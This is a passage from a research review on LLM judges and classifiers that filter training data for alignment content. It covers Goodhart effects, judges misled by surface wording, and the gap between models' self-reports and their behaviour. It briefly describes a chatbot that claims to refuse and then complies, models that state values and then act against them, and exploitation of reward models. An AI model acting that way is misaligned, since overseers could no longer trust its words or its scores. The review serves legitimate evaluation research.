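| 0.5 | +0.5 | +1.32 | +2.63 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.62 | +1.24 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.18 | +2.59 |

In the last row, selection leaves less demonstration in the average document than there was before. This happens when cov(D, score) is negative, which means that

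b·corr(D, M)·sd(M) < −sd(D)

A correlation can't be lower than −1, so the reversal also requires b·sd(M) to exceed sd(D), meaning that differences in talk must move the score more than differences in conduct do. With b = 0.5 and the spreads above, the two are equal, so no correlation could produce a reversal. A mildly biased judge is more likely to produce a smaller gain in conduct and a large amount of talk.

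Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the same situation for any goal and any error. For normal variables, they find that the goal rises in proportion to its variance plus its covariance with the error. However, they assume that the goal varies more than the error, which rules out the reversal. They also show that as the threshold rises, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected cases shrinks towards zero. A judge's scores may therefore be useful for separating the top tenth of documents from the rest but nearly useless for ranking documents within that tenth.

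These results assume that extreme errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when the error has a long tail, selecting strongly on a measure can be useless for the goal or even harmful to it. A score capped at 5 can't strictly have a long tail, so the result applies to judges only by analogy.

### Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

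Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error, an effect called regressional Goodhart. The linear model with independent variables is an example. Virtue talk is a cause of the score that the selector has ignored. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a metric that depends on the goal, on noise and on an ignored cause of this kind, and they class it as a worsened regressional effect if the ignored cause is distributed like ordinary error.

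Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure relates to the goal differently at extreme values than in the range where the relationship was observed. For example, a demonstration is twice as likely as a talk-only document to pass the original threshold, but only a third more likely to pass the stricter one.

Causal Goodhart requires someone to change the documents, not just choose among them. A developer who tells a generator to use the word "honest" more often will raise the scores without changing what anyone in the text does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also applies the term to selection. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model trained to score answers may learn to rely on length. Selecting by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

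In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious authors could get their material into training data by imitating Wikipedia's style if the filter overrates that style. A company could likewise fill its brochures with virtue words to get them into the corpus. A language model trained to write text that the judge scores highly exploits scoring errors more persistently than any such author.

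### From judge to keyword list

The small classifier that filters the full corpus in the judge's place can be worse than the judge because it learns to predict scores from whatever features of the text are easiest to use, which researchers call shortcut learning. If "honest" and "transparent" are common in high-scoring documents, the classifier can predict many scores from these words without representing who did what.

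Classifiers that need the least compute can respond to little besides wording. fastText, for example, averages numerical representations of words and short phrases and applies a linear classifier to the result. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) uses it because a classifier based on a language model would need about 6,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor to score 15 trillion tokens. The phrases in its fastText classifier contain at most three words, which is enough for "committed to honesty" but not for a description of an assistant deciding to report an error that could get it switched off.

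*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) finds that the single words that most raise a document's score in the fastText filter behind DCLM, a large open training corpus, include "Why", "Answer:", "assistant.", "Question:" and "Describe". The developers had used question-and-answer material as examples of high quality, and the filter learned to favour its format. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reproduces this setup and finds well-formed, informative texts that the classifier gives a 0 per cent chance of being high quality. These classifiers were trained on the source of each document, not on a judge's scores, so they provide only indirect evidence about judge-trained classifiers. But fastText couldn't represent a sequence of events even if it were trained on a judge's scores.

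A classifier can rely on keywords and still do well in testing. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two sets of texts that contain the same seven false facts. Only one of the sets made a model misaligned after training. A classifier that only counted words told the sets apart with 89.3 per cent accuracy. When it was trained on texts about six of the facts and tested on texts about the seventh, its accuracy fell to 59.6 per cent (guessing would give 50), because it had learned wording tied to each fact. Similarly, a classifier trained to recognise honest conduct in documents about hospitals and warehouses might do well on held-out documents about those settings but fail on documents about shipping.

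Larger encoders like the FineWeb-Edu classifier can use word order, but they may still rely on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting raised average scores in all 26 subject domains, including books and literature, where a developer might hope to find stories of good conduct.

To illustrate the possible effect of a shortcut, suppose the classifier passes 50 per cent of the demonstrations in the invented corpus, 60 per cent of the talk-only documents and 0.1 per cent of the rest. Demonstrations then make up 13.9 per cent of the selected data, about half their share under the judge's scoring.

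### Repeated filtering

Running the same judge twice over the same documents changes little, since a brochure that scored 5 the first time will probably score 5 again. Errors compound when each round produces new documents, for example when a generator imitates the documents that passed the last round. If the generator exactly reproduces the proportions of those documents, each round multiplies the ratio of demonstrations to talk-only documents by the ratio of their pass rates.

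With the classifier just described, that factor is 50/60, and five rounds reduce the ratio from 1:5 to about 1:12. With the original judge, the factor is 80/40, and five rounds raise the ratio to 32:5. Repeated filtering compounds the difference in pass rates, whichever type of document it favors, so a modest difference can determine whether talk or conduct makes up most of the selected data.

The developer may not notice, because the scores rise in both cases. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection can inflate scores in a similar process. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. Scores depend partly on luck, so choosing the highest score favors lucky results. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 percentage points with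 16 reused items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average exaggeration in the reported gain. Fresh documents would also correct for luck in document scoring, but not for a judge's bias toward talk about virtue, because the same bias would affect the new scores. Correcting that bias requires labels from people or from a judge with different errors.

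### Effects on the trained model

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested whether stricter filtering produces better language models. He trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of web text, filtered with fastText at different strengths. Average accuracy on 13 tasks first rose and then fell as the filter discarded more. Gao attributes the fall to regressional Goodhart, but in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of that effect, stricter selection should continue to raise the expected value of the goal. His other results fit a different explanation, that strict filtering removes whole kinds of text. Text resembling books held a steady share until the filter discarded about 60 per cent of documents, and then declined sharply. Such losses can harm a training set even if each remaining document is good. A model of averages, such as the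 linear one, can't capture this effect.

Filters can also help without finding what their developers were looking for. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues trained small models on web text selected for its resemblance to various high-quality collections. Stricter selection generally improved the models' answers to school science questions, but often made them worse at predicting text from those collections. The researchers conclude that the filter works mainly by removing bad text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, with enough computing power, training on unfiltered text can work best. All three studies concern general ability, so they can't establish how talk-only documents affect a model's conduct.

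Tice and colleagues measured conduct. Their synthetic documents about well-behaved AI made up only about 1 per cent of the training data, but reduced the rate of misaligned choices on one set of questions from 45 to 9 per cent. A small share of good examples can evidently be enough to change conduct, at least when the rest of the data is ordinary text. But the researchers specified an action for the AI in every document, so their result doesn't show what would happen if most of the added documents were brochures that talk about virtue without demonstrating it.

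If talk-only documents don't affect a model's conduct, the hypothetical judge's mistakes only waste space, and demonstrations are still almost 28 times as common in its selection as in the original corpus. If those documents teach a model to claim honesty without practising it, the 20,000 that passed could have more effect than the 8,000 demonstrations. The pass rates are the same in both cases, so only a training experiment can show which is true.

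## Experiments on whether judges respond to conduct or to wording

The pass rates in the previous section were invented because nobody appears to have published real ones. Researchers do not seem to have tested how a judge's score changes when either the conduct or the virtue words are altered in documents that a developer might select as alignment content. They have run similar experiments on moderating online comments, comparing chatbot answers for safety, and checking scientific claims. In each, judges reacted to irrelevant wording or missed relevant changes. Applying these results to documents about honest AI is an inference, and it is safer for some results than for others.

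### Harmful words in harmless replies

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models can apply the philosophical distinction between using words and mentioning them. The study used counterspeech, which is replies that rebut hateful or false posts. Correcting a myth about vaccines, for example, usually requires repeating part of it. Across the study's 1,826 pairs of posts and replies, the replies repeated an average of 3.4 consecutive words from the posts. Every reply opposed the post it answered, so a model that classified a reply as hate speech or misinformation had misread what the writer was doing with the repeated words.

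GPT-4 had the lowest average error of the three models tested on this task, but it still mistook mention for use in 20 per cent (plus or minus about 9 points) of the replies to hate speech and 23 per cent of the replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo made this mistake in only 7 and 8 per cent of replies, but it also mistook half of the real misinformation for mention.

Gligorić and colleagues then asked the models whether each text was hateful or misinformation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the replies as hateful and 10 per cent as misinformation. Mistaking mention for use apparently contributed, since GPT-4 flagged 16 per cent of the replies it had misread as use and only 5 per cent of those it had read correctly. Some replies may be hard to classify on any question, so this confusion may not have caused all of the difference.

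GPT-4's errors seem to depend on particular words. It wrongly flagged 12 per cent of replies to hatred of Jews, but less than 1 per cent of replies to hatred of migrants. Replies containing "mRNA" or "gene" drew more false alarms, while those containing blunt words such as "fake" and "lying" drew fewer, so GPT-4 recognised a correction more easily when the writer labelled it as one. Quotation marks, the formal sign of mention, didn't help. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 25 per cent of those with quotation marks and 10 per cent of those without, perhaps because people tend to quote the harshest language word for word.

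Gligorić and colleagues removed most of these errors with a prompt that defined the distinction, gave examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering. False alarms fell to 1.6 per cent for hate speech and 4.2 per cent for misinformation, while the share of real hate speech and misinformation that GPT-4 caught fell by only two or three percentage points. GPT-4 could evidently draw the distinction in most cases but often didn't unless the prompt asked it to.

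These models are now several generations old. The experiment also found only that bad words made good counterspeech look bad. For alignment content, the concern is that good words may make an empty brochure look good. A judge that scored texts by the associations of their words would make both errors, but the experiment didn't test for the second.

### Newer models and separate criteria

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) is the closest thing to a re-test on recent models, though it uses different texts and a different design. In its moderation tasks, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older open models each judged the same texts by three separate criteria: offensive wording, excluding words that were mild, joking or quoted; the author's harmful intent; and instructions or details that a reader could copy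 to do harm.

On a sample of public comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94 per cent of the texts that broke the wording criterion, but only 63 per cent of its verdicts were correct because it also flagged many texts that the criterion allowed. Under the intent criterion, it caught only 33 per cent of violations, and Gemini caught 25 per cent. Both models readily flagged offensive words but often missed hostility that wasn't obvious from the wording.

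Some texts break one criterion and not another. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" expresses violent intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1, one of the older models, flagged it under both criteria. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the models got both verdicts right on texts where the correct verdicts for intent and instructions differed. In conversations between users and chatbots, GPT-5.2 got both right for 17 per cent of such texts and Gemini for 7 per cent. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right 25 per cent of the time, so the lower scores suggest that the models tended to give the same verdict under both criteria. Yet both models agreed at least 90 per cent of the time with the conversations' original labels, which don't separate the criteria.

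The labels in this study come from fixed thresholds applied to scores by another model, GPT-4.1, so some of the apparent errors may be GPT-4.1's mistakes. Five people checked 200 texts, with extra weight on cases where the criteria conflict. Their majority view matched the labels in 84 per cent of cases for intent and 98 per cent for instructions, so bad labels probably don't explain most of the failures.

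The result gives developers reason to doubt that a judge always measures the property named in its rubric. If a model fails to distinguish harmful intent from harmful instructions, it may also fail to distinguish an assistant's honest conduct from a text's generally honest tone. The study didn't test that second pair, and the difference between telling the truth and praising truthfulness may be easier to detect.

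### An apology before a harmful answer

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested something closer to self-description. They added a fixed sentence to the start of chatbot answers to risky requests. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that aircraft spray the public with secret chemicals. The altered answer opens with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this," and the ten tweets follow unchanged. The chatbot says it refuses and then complies, much as the hospital assistant in the earlier example claimed to be honest while lying.

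Eleven judges compared each original answer with its apologetic version and either chose the safer one or rated them equally safe. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points (the share of comparisons that version won minus the share it lost). The figure was 83 for GPT-4o and 67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R favoured the version without the apology by 49 points.

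Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treat a tie as the only correct answer, though arguably even an empty disclaimer gives a reader a faint warning. The design also magnifies small preferences, because the two texts are otherwise identical. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two different models and added the apology to all the answers from one of them. That model's win rate moved by up to 15 points, and by more than 2 points with nine of the eleven judges. This is much less than 97, but it could still reverse the ranking of two models that are about equally safe.

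The judges didn't reward every conventional sign of good behaviour. An invented citation made little difference or counted against the answer, and a closing offer of further help had little effect on most judges. The apology probably works because chatbots often apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, which makes apologies a good predictor of safe answers. The word "honest" could become a similar cue if the texts a judge learned from often apply it to characters who behave honestly. The experiment can't show how strong that cue would be.

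Judges that agreed more often with human annotators weren't consistently harder to mislead. The judges matched the majority of three annotators in 62 to 71 per cent of comparisons. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge can agree with the annotators by recognising apologies. All eleven judges date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may no longer be misled by this sentence.

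### Invariance and construct sensitivity

The apology experiment changes something irrelevant to safety and checks whether the verdict stays the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a judge can pass every test of this kind and still be useless. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives stable readings but doesn't measure temperature. They also require the verdict to change when the property being judged changes. Psychologists call the property an instrument is supposed to measure its construct, and an instrument has construct validity to the degree that it measures that property.

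For a judge J, a text x and an edited version Tx, the two requirements give two numbers:

S = P(J(x) = J(Tx)), for edits that leave the construct unchanged

R = P(J(x) ≠ J(Tx)), for edits that change the construct

S is called invariance and R is called construct sensitivity. Both should be close to 1. In the warehouse log, an assistant admits a miscount to the manager. If the construct is honest conduct, rewriting the log as a memo or adding the sentence "The assistant valued honesty" doesn't change the construct. Having the assistant tell the manager that the count is correct does change it, even if the rest of the text stays the same.

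Neither S nor R determines the other. A judge that gives every document a 3 has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. An average of S and R can't replace the pair, because both of these useless judges would average 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that all the combinations in between are also possible by considering a judge whose probabilities of changing its verdict after irrelevant and relevant edits are set independently.

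When judges give graded scores, someone has to decide how large a difference in score counts as a different verdict. A higher cut-off raises S and lowers R, so one judge can appear more sensitive than another only because its cut-off is lower. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues ask every judge for graded scores, apply the cut-off themselves and compare the judges at similar levels of S.

S also depends on which irrelevant edits the test includes. Suppose a judge only looks for the word "honest". Changing the log's layout never changes its score, but adding the sentence about valuing honesty always does. Its R is zero for the edit in which the assistant lies, because that edit doesn't add or remove the word. A developer who tested only layout and word order would conclude that this judge is very stable.

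### Seven judges of scientific claims

Chen and colleagues measured both numbers for seven judges in four domains. The judges assessed whether a claim goes further than its evidence allows. One kind of edit widened the claim's scope, for instance by changing "this basin" to "all basins" in the sentence "The method may improve performance in this basin". Another strengthened the commitment, for instance by deleting "may". The irrelevant edits changed the format, register or clause order.

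Human annotators decided which edits changed the construct, so that language models were not tested against their own opinions. One family of models wrote the edits and a second checked them mechanically. Three annotators then read each pair of sentences without knowing which had been edited, and said whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. Any two annotators agreed on 85 per cent of items on average, and a majority confirmed the intended effect for 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the construct. The models used as judges came from other families.

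Harmless edits were harder to produce, and only 96 of 190 were kept. Chen and colleagues excluded both types that made sentences longer, because the annotators agreed too rarely on whether these edits changed the claim. The generating model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a new claim. Even after a filter removed most of these phrases, one annotator still held that adding detail changes a sentence's claim.

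The table gives the results at a cut-off where each judge has an S of at least 0.90.

| Judge | S | R | R for scope | R for strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
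| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the relevant ones. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 missed more than two relevant changes in five. The judges did have some sensitivity to the construct, since they changed their verdict about six times as often after a relevant edit as after an irrelevant one (31.9 against 5.5 per cent). But a developer who had measured only S would not have known how many relevant changes the judges missed.

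All seven judges detected wider scope more often than stronger commitment, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was negligible. Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of at least 0.10 and found one of 0.121, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.05 to 0.19. The division isn't clean, because judges detected the removal of conditions, which counts as a strength edit, more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit. A grouping devised afterwards fits the data somewhat better. According to the paper's abstract, a prompt that demands accuracy has opposite effects on the two kinds of edit, but the body lists this as not measured.

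One type of edit restates a single observation as a standing property. A similar change matters for alignment content, where replacing "The assistant reported its error in March" with "The assistant reports its errors" turns a record of an act into a claim about character. The judges registered the scientific version of this edit 36 per cent of the time. That figure rests on only 26 of the 45 edits of this type. The annotators had no unusual trouble agreeing about the edits, but they found that the generating model had often left the claim unchanged.

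Judges could do better or worse on changes in conduct than on these edits. Most of the edits altered a word or a clause, and a judge might well detect a much larger change, such as a confession turning into a lie. All seven judges are also small or inexpensive models, and a flagship model could be more sensitive, although a developer with billions of pages to label has good reason to prefer a cheap one. Coarse grading may also have lowered R, because a judge can detect a change and still give the same grade. However, none of the irrelevant edits added praise or moral vocabulary, so the S of 0.945 is not evidence that a judge would ignore such words.

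### Labels that wording alone can predict

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with existing labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that the labels often prevent this check from revealing low sensitivity. They trained simple predictors that used a text's length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters, but not its meaning as such. They then tried to predict the labels in five public collections that researchers use to test judges and reward models.

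Four of the five collections contain pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. The predictors picked the marked answer in 55 to 67 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. The lowest figure was for RM-Bench, whose designers varied the style of every pair. The highest was for human votes in MT-Bench, which could mean that people prefer certain surface features, such as length. RewardBench's designers had tried to stop judges from scoring better by preferring long answers. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7 per cent of its pairs.

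A judge that scores documents sees them one at a time, so the figures for single texts are more relevant than those for pairs. For single texts, the predictors' agreement with the labels ranged from 0.07 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues describe these scores as reassuringly low compared with the 55 to 67 per cent for pairs, but those percentages aren't corrected for chance. When corrected, they run from 0.10 to 0.35, which is nearly the same as the range for single texts. In both formats, wording predicts a modest part of the labels, and most of the agreement remains to be explained by something else.

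The danger is much greater when a label records how a text was made. Chen and colleagues examined one such collection, built by some of the same researchers, where the label depends on the text's role in a generated pair. Their predictors classified 99.6 per cent of those pairs correctly without assessing the construct at all. A judge that agrees almost perfectly with this collection's labels may be measuring only length.

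Alignment content is easily labelled this way. A developer can ask a generator for 1,000 stories about honest assistants and 1,000 about dishonest ones, then test a judge by treating the request behind each story as its correct label. If the generator puts the word "honest" in most of the first group, the word-matching judge described above will score very well, but it will fail on the warehouse log, which never uses the word. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how well a predictor limited to surface features does on the same labels. The further that score falls below human agreement, the more a judge can show that it measures something beyond surface features. If people would agree with 95 per cent of the labels and a word count would match 93 per cent, even an excellent judge could show almost nothing more on that test set.

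### Criteria with several readings

All these experiments assume that one verdict is correct. A rubric that awards points for how strongly a text "reflects honesty in AI systems" may not supply one, because the phrase, like "an honest document", could refer to the text's topic, the conduct it depicts or the text itself. Someone reading the rubric could ask which was meant, but a judge told to return a number from 0 to 5 has to pick a reading, and the score doesn't show which one it picked.

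Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call this process ambiguity collapse. It occurs when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a language model produces only one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle the matter. Their argument is conceptual and they ran no experiment. One of their examples is a rubric OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which different political traditions understand differently, so the judge has to take a side to apply it.

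They distinguish two sources of the problem. An ambiguous term has several meanings, like "reflects honesty" above, and a definition in the rubric can choose among them. A vague term has one meaning with unclear boundaries, and a definition helps less. Suppose the warehouse assistant admits the miscount only after the manager has started asking questions. Even a rubric that clearly asks for honest conduct may leave unclear whether this deserves a 2 or a 4. The judge will return one of them anyway, and the score will look as certain to the developer as any other.

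Comparing several judges reveals the problem only when their judgments differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a panel of models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. The models' judgments of what counted as humanity's benefit differed in 85 per cent of scenarios, which shows a developer that the principle can be read in more than one way. If every model had made the same choice, the principle would have been just as ambiguous, but nobody would have noticed. Similarly, five judges may all give the brochure a 5 because they all take the criterion to require only that a document be about honesty.

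On that reading, a 5 for the brochure is correct, and so is the judge's failure to react when an assistant's confession becomes a lie, because the topic hasn't changed. A low R can therefore come from a judge that can't follow the conduct or from a rubric that doesn't clearly cover it. The counterspeech experiment offers some evidence on how much each contributes. In one version of the prompt, Gligorić and colleagues added only a definition of use and mention and a statement that mentioning hateful or false language doesn't make a text hateful or false. GPT-4's false alarms fell from 8.9 to 5.4 per cent for hate speech and from 10.2 to 7.3 per cent for misinformation. Unclear instructions thus account for some of the errors, but more than half remained after the instructions were clarified.

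## Whether virtue language predicts conduct

A judge that rewards talk about honesty would still find honest conduct if the two usually appeared together. In the linear model of selection above, a judge moderately biased toward talk selected slightly more conduct than an unbiased one when talk and conduct had a correlation of +0.5. Researchers don't seem to have measured this correlation in training documents, but they have measured whether language models and companies that claim good qualities also show them.

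### How 25 models described themselves

Earlier researchers mostly gave models questionnaires written for people. If the answers failed to predict behaviour, that might have been because human personality traits describe models badly. To rule this out, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about habits that vary between models, such as flattering the user or refusing harmless requests. One is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

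Contreras then looked for items whose scores rose and fell together across models, and built five scales from 100 of them. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Deference covers staying within instructions and withholding judgment, and guardedness covers caution and refusal. Boldness covers original and opinionated answers, and verbosity covers disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue. None of the scales measures honesty. Responsiveness comes closest to general virtue, and Contreras describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor. The models described themselves consistently, with correlations of at least .965 between the first 15 runs and the last 15.

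To see how the models behaved, Contreras sent each one 20 everyday requests five times, collecting 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the five traits. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) also served as judges, each rating every reply except those from its own developer's models. The table shows how the models' average scores correlated, on a scale from −1 to 1.

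| Trait | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The mean correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09, with a 95 per cent interval from −.07 to .18. If both scores were normally distributed, a model whose self-report was above the median on a trait would have about a 53 per cent chance of being above the median in the human ratings. That is hardly better than a coin toss, and roughly what the theory of cheap talk predicts.

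Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain most of the gap between them and the models' self-reports. Contreras estimates that even perfect self-reports would have correlated with the ratings at between .55 and .78, depending on the trait. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people and judges agreed best about it, yet self-reports didn't track it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while the human raters put it slightly above average. Verbosity is a partial exception, since its correlation of .40 with the ratings is 71 per cent of the highest that the noise allowed. But self-reported verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words a model wrote.

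Twenty-five models is a small sample, and several come from the same developers. The interval for verbosity runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The requests may also have given some traits little chance to appear. On the four requests aimed at guardedness, self-reports correlated with human ratings at .35, although each model's score was based on only a few ratings.

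Sixty of the 300 items described a situation and asked the model to choose a response. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same habits. The gap may therefore be partly between questionnaires and ordinary conversation, not only between talk and conduct.

### Judges and self-reports on responsiveness

Self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. If that difference is real, a developer who checked the models' self-descriptions against the judges' ratings would have thought them fairly accurate, but people reading similar replies would have disagreed.

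The evidence for a real difference between the two correlations is weak. A test comparing them gives p = .042, just under the usual threshold of .05. Contreras ran the test on one trait without correcting for the four others, and notes that the result wouldn't be significant after such a correction.

It is also possible that self-reports, people and judges all measured the same trait with different amounts of error. Suppose one common factor lies behind all three scores, and their correlations with it are s, h and j, none of them negative. Then

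r(self, judges) × r(humans, judges) = (s·j)(h·j) = s·h·j² ≤ s·h = r(self, humans)

because j² can't exceed 1. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings should therefore be at least as large as the product of the other two, which Contreras puts at .32. The observed figure of .18 falls short by .14, but the 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from −.36 to +.07, so a single common factor remains possible. An earlier version of the analysis had rejected it. Contreras then found that the scoring had combined items pointing in opposite directions, and the corrected scores weakened the result.

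The correlation between judges and self-reports rose from .53 to .67 after Contreras controlled for the length, formatting and exclamation marks of the replies, so if the two do share something that people don't, it isn't an obvious feature of style. Contreras suggests that training may give models a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Such a standard would be a problem for a developer who has one model write stories about good assistants and another score them, because the first could write assistants that sound good and the second could score them highly, regardless of what the assistants do.

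### Stated values and chosen actions

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those they reveal in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, comparing the principles a model states when asked general questions with its decisions in concrete cases. Social psychologists call a mismatch between the two a value-action gap, and its size in language models depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

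Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, such as religion in the United States or work in India. The models then chose between an action that fitted the value and one that went against it. Their choices matched their stated values in 81 to 86 per cent of the 7,392 cases. The models agreed with most values, which raises the match expected by chance. A model that randomly favoured the value 75 per cent of the time in each task would match itself in 62.5 per cent of cases.

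A mismatch is hypocrisy only when a model endorses a value and then chooses against it, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo did the opposite, rejecting a value and then choosing the action that expressed it. A judge that trusted endorsements would therefore be wrong far more often about Claude Sonnet 4, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo had more mismatches overall.

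The "actions" were also sentences to choose from, such as a first-person account of taking charge of a team. Choosing one is only slightly closer to conduct than agreeing with a value. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, came closer to ordinary use by having 25 models write advice for people facing a dilemma. A judge then decided which of two prepared courses of action the advice supported. This is much easier than rating a trait, and the judge's answers matched the researchers' own in all 100 cases they checked. The models' stated values predicted their advice poorly. For example, many endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended acting on impulse.

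*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether models follow their stated values more closely when they reason about them first. For everyday dilemmas, each model said which of Schwartz's ten values its advice should encourage or discourage, then wrote the advice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning. A judge identified the values in the advice. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between the stated values and the advice, direct advice scored between .44 and .48, compared with the .28 to .31 expected from random answers. Reasoning first lowered the score for three of the four models (GPT-4o's fell from .453 to .415) and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

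These declines are small, and reasoning can give a model good grounds to depart from a value it endorsed in the abstract. But Rakshit and colleagues also found that some values, including achievement and power, often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning and were then missing from its advice. A document that records only an agent's deliberations may therefore be a poor guide to what the agent did.

All these researchers observed models as they were, but Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, also changed what the models said about themselves. A prompt to adopt an agreeable persona greatly increased self-reported agreeableness, but had little or no consistent effect on how often the models gave in to a user's opinion. Without such prompts, about 24 per cent of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Only 52 per cent of those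 ran in the direction psychologists find in people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some larger models did better, but only Qwen3 235B, which matched the human direction in 82 per cent of cases, was clearly above chance. This test would miss a model that behaved consistently with its self-description in ways that don't resemble human patterns.

### Intentions about a specific task

Some of the same researchers later found that self-reports did predict behaviour under some conditions. Even in people, a broad trait such as conscientiousness rarely correlates above .20 with a particular act. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions toward a specific task. One item, for a card game that measures risk-taking, reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to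 flip cards carefully".

The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and prompts, and checked whether its behaviour varied with its stated intentions. When the task followed in the same conversation, the correlation averaged .40 across three tasks, within the range psychologists report between people's intentions and behaviour. It was .67 for honesty (measured by how well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy), .47 for resisting or following a user's opinion, and .22 for the card game. Broad personality scores barely predicted behaviour under the same conditions. Average correlations for individual models ranged from .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to act against its stated intentions.

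A fourth task measured implicit bias and found a strong negative correlation (−.59). Models that said more firmly that they intended to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. The self-reports are informative, but anyone who selected models for their professed fairness would get more biased answers.

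When the questions and the task came in separate conversations, the models' answers still predicted their behavior on honesty and implicit bias, but no longer predicted whether they would defer to the user's opinion. On that task, the models seem to have acted on their answers only when those answers were in the same conversation.

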